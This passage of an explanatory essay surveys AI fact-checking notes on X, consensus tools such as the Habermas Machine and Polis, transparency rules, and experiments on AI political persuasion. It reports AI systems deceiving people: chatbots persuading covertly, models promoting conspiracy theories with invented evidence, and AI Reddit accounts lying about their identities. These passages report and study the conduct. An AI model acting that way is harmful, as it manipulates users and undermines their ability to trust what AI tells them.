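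In June 2026 this system wrote 52% of the notes that X showed widely but used only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. The daily number of such notes, from people and AI together, has grown by 86% since AI writers arrived. On 42% of the posts that received one, no human had proposed a note. Only about a tenth of the posts for which the system submitted a note ended up showing one of its notes, so most attempts still fail.

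In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) independently ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 fact-checking notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among neutral raters and smaller among right-leaning raters. Yet X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes.

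Timing probably explains much of this contradiction. X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. The algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes. There was no significant difference in how many AI and human notes would have appeared.

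Both studies measure whether raters approved of the notes, not whether the notes were true. This matters more as AI takes over the writing, because SpaceXAI trains its note-writing model on what people previously found helpful. Such a model may learn to sound neutral and well sourced, and raters who don't open the links could let its errors through. SpaceXAI does have a model that compares a note's sources with the pictures or video in the post. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes another approach X is trying, in which a model revises its draft after volunteers rate it and suggest changes.

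Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes extending such notes to the whole web. A small card would appear in the browser beside a doubtful claim. AI would write the note and predict whether a large majority of readers would find it helpful, so it could appear before they rated it. Forethought assumes about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per post and estimates a cost of $0.01 to $0.10. At the upper figure, a post with 5,000 readers would cost 0.002 cents per reader. The estimate may be low, since SpaceXAI's note writer produces up to six drafts and searches the web, but even ten times the cost would be trivial for widely read posts. Forethought's four other sketches describe tools to highlight misleading rhetoric, track how reliable public figures have been, test AI systems for honesty and bias, and trace claims to their origins.

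### Defence without a referee

Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) includes tools like these in d/acc, a wider programme to speed up defensive and decentralising technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Buterin thinks freedom does better where defence is easy, citing Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect it from its neighbours.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin divided defence into four kinds. Two are physical, one against large threats such as tanks and the other against small ones such as viruses. The other two concern information. One deals with acts that nearly everyone agrees are attacks, such as fraud. The other, information defence, deals with harder cases, such as possible misinformation, where people disagree about who is attacking whom.

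For those cases, Buterin wants a way to find what everyone would agree is misinformation without having to trust a referee. Community Notes fits well because no official or editor chooses the notes. In *Community Notes*, a talk at an Ethereum conference, Baxter (2024) said the mechanism is meant to be "credibly neutral". Buterin has since counted Community Notes among d/acc's successes, along with prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

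Defensive and offensive tools are harder to tell apart for information than for disease. An air filter that protects against disease has no obvious use as a weapon, but a model that predicts which notes opposing camps will accept could also help a propagandist write something that both camps believe.

### Helping opponents write a common statement

The Habermas Machine, which a Google DeepMind team described in *Science* in 2024, is meant to help people reach agreement, whereas bridging picks out agreement that already exists. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for each group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then picked a winner by treating the predicted rankings as votes. Members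 criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and their views on the questions moved closer together. Groups also moved closer in a further test with about 200 people recruited to reflect the British population. The margin over human mediators is modest, and those mediators were fellow participants without professional training. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group could unite behind a false statement.

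Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the economist Glen Weyl build a political programme around such tools in their book *Plurality* (2024). They want technology that helps people cooperate across their differences without erasing those differences. Their best-known example is Taiwan's use of Polis, an online tool in which people vote on one another's statements. As Wojcik and colleagues explain, Polis sorts participants into clusters of opinion and promotes statements that win support in every cluster. Taiwan used it in 2015 to find points of agreement on how to regulate Uber. Polis shares its basic idea with Community Notes but applies it to what people want, where there may be no factually correct answer.

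### Rules for AI that talks to the public

Some advocates want legal or professional standards as well as tools. *Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper by Owain Evans, Lukas Finnveden and others, proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that a good system of the day could have recognised as probably false. Negligent falsehoods are easier to judge than lies, because evaluators don't have to establish what the system believed or intended. Institutions would test systems before and after release. *Truthful AI* also warns that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship.

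Existing law is more modest. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor, but it doesn't cover chatbots. The US Congress has passed no law specifically on AI in elections, which leaves the matter to the states and to older rules. In 2024, for example, the Federal Communications Commission applied existing limits on automated calls to AI-generated voices.

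In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether telling people they are talking to AI protects them. A week before Article 50 took effect, 1,500 British adults each discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and hide that aim. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for.

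Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 points with the label, but by only 6.3 points when people could read the instructions. The label probably failed because people already knew they had talked to a chatbot (at least 98% in every group). A label may still help with pictures or posts, whose origin is less obvious.

The result is good evidence that a notice should state what a chatbot is trying to do. However, the researchers chose issues on which people had proved easy to persuade, and the effect may fade as people get used to such notices. A dishonest campaign could also misstate its purpose, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be binding and auditable. The notice did not help people tell good arguments from bad ones, so it might weaken an accurate health campaign as much as a deceptive one. Participants who saw the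 notice also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable.

### Who would use the tools, and who would control them

Forethought concedes that most people won't go looking for tools that correct them. Even Community Notes struggles to hold its volunteers' attention. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that many notes get few or no ratings and that contributors rarely see their work have any effect. The commenter who stressed clerical work also thought motivation might be the larger part of the problem, because people who feel threatened care more about loyalty to their side than about accuracy.

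Forethought answers that a tool can help people who never choose to use it. Platforms and browsers could build it in, as X did with Community Notes. Experts could use it on everyone's behalf, much as forecasters use weather satellites. A politician who expects journalists to check her record may also make fewer false claims. Community Notes supports the argument for building tools in, since its notes reach people who have never rated one. The deterrent effect is plausible, but it depends on voters punishing politicians for false claims.

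Building tools into platforms makes the other main objection more serious, namely that whoever runs a trusted tool gains power over what people believe. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes one version of this, "trust lock-in", in which a mediocre or biased tool wins early trust, recommends itself over its rivals and becomes hard to replace. The essay's main remedy is openness, so that outsiders can inspect how a tool works and settle disputes about it. It also suggests that organisations that can't afford to build the best tools could evaluate them publicly. It still favours moving early, arguing that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway.

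X publishes the scoring algorithm and ratings for Community Notes, and SpaceXAI has released the code of its AI note writer, so outsiders can check whether the company follows its own rules. But the company can still change those rules, and it owns the platform, the largest AI note writer and the models that do the writing. Finnveden suggests a check that doesn't depend on one owner's goodwill, in which groups with opposing politics each train an AI to seek the truth and see whether the systems reach the same answers.

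## How much AI persuasion changes beliefs, in experiments and in elections

Both the warnings about AI and the plans for better tools assume that AI can change what large numbers of people believe. Sceptics doubt this, including the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who argued in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* in 2023 that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown. They wrote that false content was plentiful and easy to produce long before AI, and that most people saw little of it because it mainly reaches a small minority who look for it. They therefore expected that producing more would make little difference to most people. They also expected more realistic fakes and messages tailored to each reader to have little effect.

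Experiments have since shown that AI can be very persuasive, and the sceptics have adjusted their argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder. He expects these obstacles to limit good uses as well as bad ones, since a chatbot can only help people quit smoking if they listen to it.

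Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because volunteers agree in advance to read long messages, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the chatbot by default. A doorstep canvasser first has to get people to listen. The sceptics therefore accept most of the experimental results but dispute what they mean for politics.

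### How far AI moves people who are listening

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. Ordinary members of the public moved participants' opinions by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after choosing the issues themselves and being paid to do about eight hours of research. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

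Forty-three of the debaters then came back for coaching. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it still beat them by about 4 points. The AI normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. It tied with the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, which cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information it supplies, which helps only if people read it.

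Other experiments also suggest that AI changes beliefs mainly by giving people information. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that gave people relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade them, lowered their belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.6 points, about as much as a chatbot that was told to persuade. The effect was far weaker when the researchers told the chatbot not to use evidence or reasoned counterargument.

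Tailoring messages to the individual seems to matter much less. Simon reports that tailoring added little in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a British study of 19 models, although conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than fixed messages. Argyle (2025) found that neither tailoring nor conversation was much more persuasive than a single generic message. The studies disagree about conversation, but both are evidence against the old fear that AI would find each voter's psychological weaknesses.

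AI changes people's views on candidates less than their views on policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes US trials in which a six-minute conversation with AI shifted support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100, which is still more than a video advertisement usually does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found, in experiments with 19,145 people, that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

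### Does persuasion favour the truth?

AI persuasion would be less worrying if it worked better for true claims than for false ones, the asymmetry Finnveden hopes for. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

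The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief in the conspiracy theory started at an average of 55 on a 100-point scale. It fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when the AI argued for it. The difference between the sizes of these two effects was small enough to be chance. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger, and they came away trusting AI more. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, promoted conspiracies just as readily and nearly as effectively.

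One result suggested an advantage for truth. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Arguing for the false theory made many people a little more suspicious, while arguing against it led a smaller number to largely give it up.

A simple instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments made a much bigger difference. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues with 818 people, the rise in belief when the model promoted the theory shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall when it argued against the theory stayed at 11.0. The rise shrank partly because, in about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't really argue for it, and often ended up arguing against it once it began setting out the facts.

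When the model did try, it still persuaded some people with a misleading selection of true statements, which fact-checking each claim would not catch. The instruction also offers little protection against a dishonest operator, who can leave it out.

Developers can build some of that protection into the model itself. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked four leading models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied, and they raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations and lowered belief by 14 points. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the ranking is out of date, but the results show that a powerful model can refuse such requests and that developers don't always ensure it does.

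Corrections worked well in the first experiment. After the misleading conversations, participants learned that the AI had deceived them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes and addressed the exact falsehoods each person had read. Voters misled by a chatbot outside an experiment will rarely get such a quick and specific correction.

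People were also more careful about what they would say in public. Costello and colleagues asked participants in the last experiment to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by about 24 percentage points. After the AI argued for it, that proportion rose by at most 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. The posts were only mock-ups, but the result suggests that it may be harder for false beliefs to spread from person to person than for AI to instill them.

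Listeners don't reliably notice falsehoods during the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had lied to them. Whether AI persuasion favours the truth therefore depends mostly on the people who build and run the systems.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, 2,782 of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants rated the same policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not planned this follow-up, but its results fit with *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 36 to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

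Effects on behaviour may fade faster. In another of the team's experiments, AI persuaded people to give Save the Children an average of 14.7 pence more from a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. Some months later, when the same people received a new bonus, the researchers could no longer detect an effect. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that giving away a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations.

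The fading of AI's persuasive effects makes the slow decline in public reasoning that pessimists fear less likely, unless people have persuasive conversations with AI repeatedly. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Fading matters less to a campaign that reaches voters in the last week before an election.

### Who would have the conversation?

Most of these experiments made sure that people paid attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment closer to ordinary use, in which 3,160 people had access to a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive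 conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. This is the best evidence the sceptics have, but it concerns only one policy, and a slanted chatbot would have more chances to persuade users on a topic they raised more often.

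Campaigns that contact voters themselves have the same trouble getting a conversation started. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of US campaigns that use AI to hold text conversations, thousands of them in a day. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people, 1,700 reply, and each of them ends up 1.9 points closer to its position, the lasting effect in Hackenburg's follow-up. The average shift per person targeted is then

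0.017 × 1.9 ≈ 0.03 points

With the immediate effect of 12.9 points, it would be about 0.2. Even that may be too high, since people who answer a campaign's texts may already support it. But 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more, so a few voters may get far more persuasion than participants in the experiments did.

A small effect can still be worth paying for if it is cheap. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which Simon cites, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Their estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which AI does little to reduce. At those rates, a campaign could persuade 1.3 to 2.1 times as many voters for the same money, which is useful but not transformative.

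Those who worry about AI reply that popular chatbots already have an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, and about half of US adults use them. If every popular chatbot slanted its answers in the same direction and moved its users by the one point found in Kalla's experiment, opinion among all adults would shift by about half a point. This estimate and the one for the texting campaign use different measures of opinion, so the comparison is rough, but half a point is many times what the texting campaign would achieve, and it could decide a close election. In this case, the danger comes much less from campaigns that buy AI tools than from whoever controls the chatbots, or from several companies sharing the same bias.

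Campaigns can also try to influence the answers chatbots give voters. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that recommended setting out candidates' positions more clearly online, because chatbots draw on campaign websites and party platforms. Chatbots also often cite YouTube clips of old interviews. Such efforts could make chatbots' answers better informed, or they could reward whichever campaign is best at writing for machines. So far few Americans ask chatbots about elections, which limits the effect either way.

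One real-world case suggests that AI can persuade people who haven't volunteered for an experiment. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. According to Linch, the AI accounts appear to have been better at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's users. They did this partly by lying, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, so this was manipulation as well as persuasion. It is also unusually easy to change minds on the forum, because people go there to hear opposing arguments. Overall, Linch guesses that AI's persuasive ability, in the broad sense, is between that of an average person and an average professional.

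### What happened in 2024

Effective deepfakes were not as widespread in the 2024 elections as many experts had predicted. There were some abuses, such as calls before the New Hampshire primary in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told voters not to vote. But The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024), published that August, described American campaigns as wary of the technology, and some as more willing to buy AI for organising email lists than for talking to voters. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University later examined 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world. They found that half were not intended to deceive, and judged that the deceptive ones could have been imitated cheaply without AI.

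This supports the sceptics' point that false content has always been plentiful. It provides little evidence about chatbots that argue with voters one at a time, because few campaigns were using them in 2024.

Covert foreign campaigns also achieved little at first. OpenAI has reported since 2024 on influence operations that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's content spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But that report is more than two years old and covers only operations that OpenAI caught. Hackenburg and colleagues cite more recent reports of covert operations that use AI for two-way conversations.

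### The 2026 midterms

AI became an ordinary campaign tool in 2026. According to Tadepalli, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted at least $187 million in spending on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and then lost heavily. Polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, voters should have swung late towards the Republicans, but they swung towards the Democrats.

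The result rules out an enormous effect, but it can't show that the advertisements failed, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without them. A net drop of four points could mean that the advertisements did nothing, or that they gained half a point while everything else took away four and a half. Comparing the result with the polls doesn't solve this problem. Polls can be wrong for many other reasons, such as when pollsters misjudge who will turn out, and they already count anyone an advertisement won over before the pollster called. Campaigns also tend to spend most where they are in trouble, which can make useful advertising look harmful.

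Spending on AI-made advertisements is also a poor measure of AI persuasion. Viewers can't ask a video questions or receive 300-word replies, even if AI helped to produce it. The money would probably have paid for conventional advertisements otherwise, so the relevant comparison is between AI-made and conventional advertisements. To compare their effects, a campaign would have to randomly assign voters to see one kind or the other and then survey both groups.

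Election results can be misleading evidence of whether AI persuasion works. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters whom the group had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 replied, or about 1%. Taylor won easily, but with so few replies, her victory doesn't show that the chatbot was responsible. The Republican defeat in November likewise doesn't prove that AI persuasion fails.
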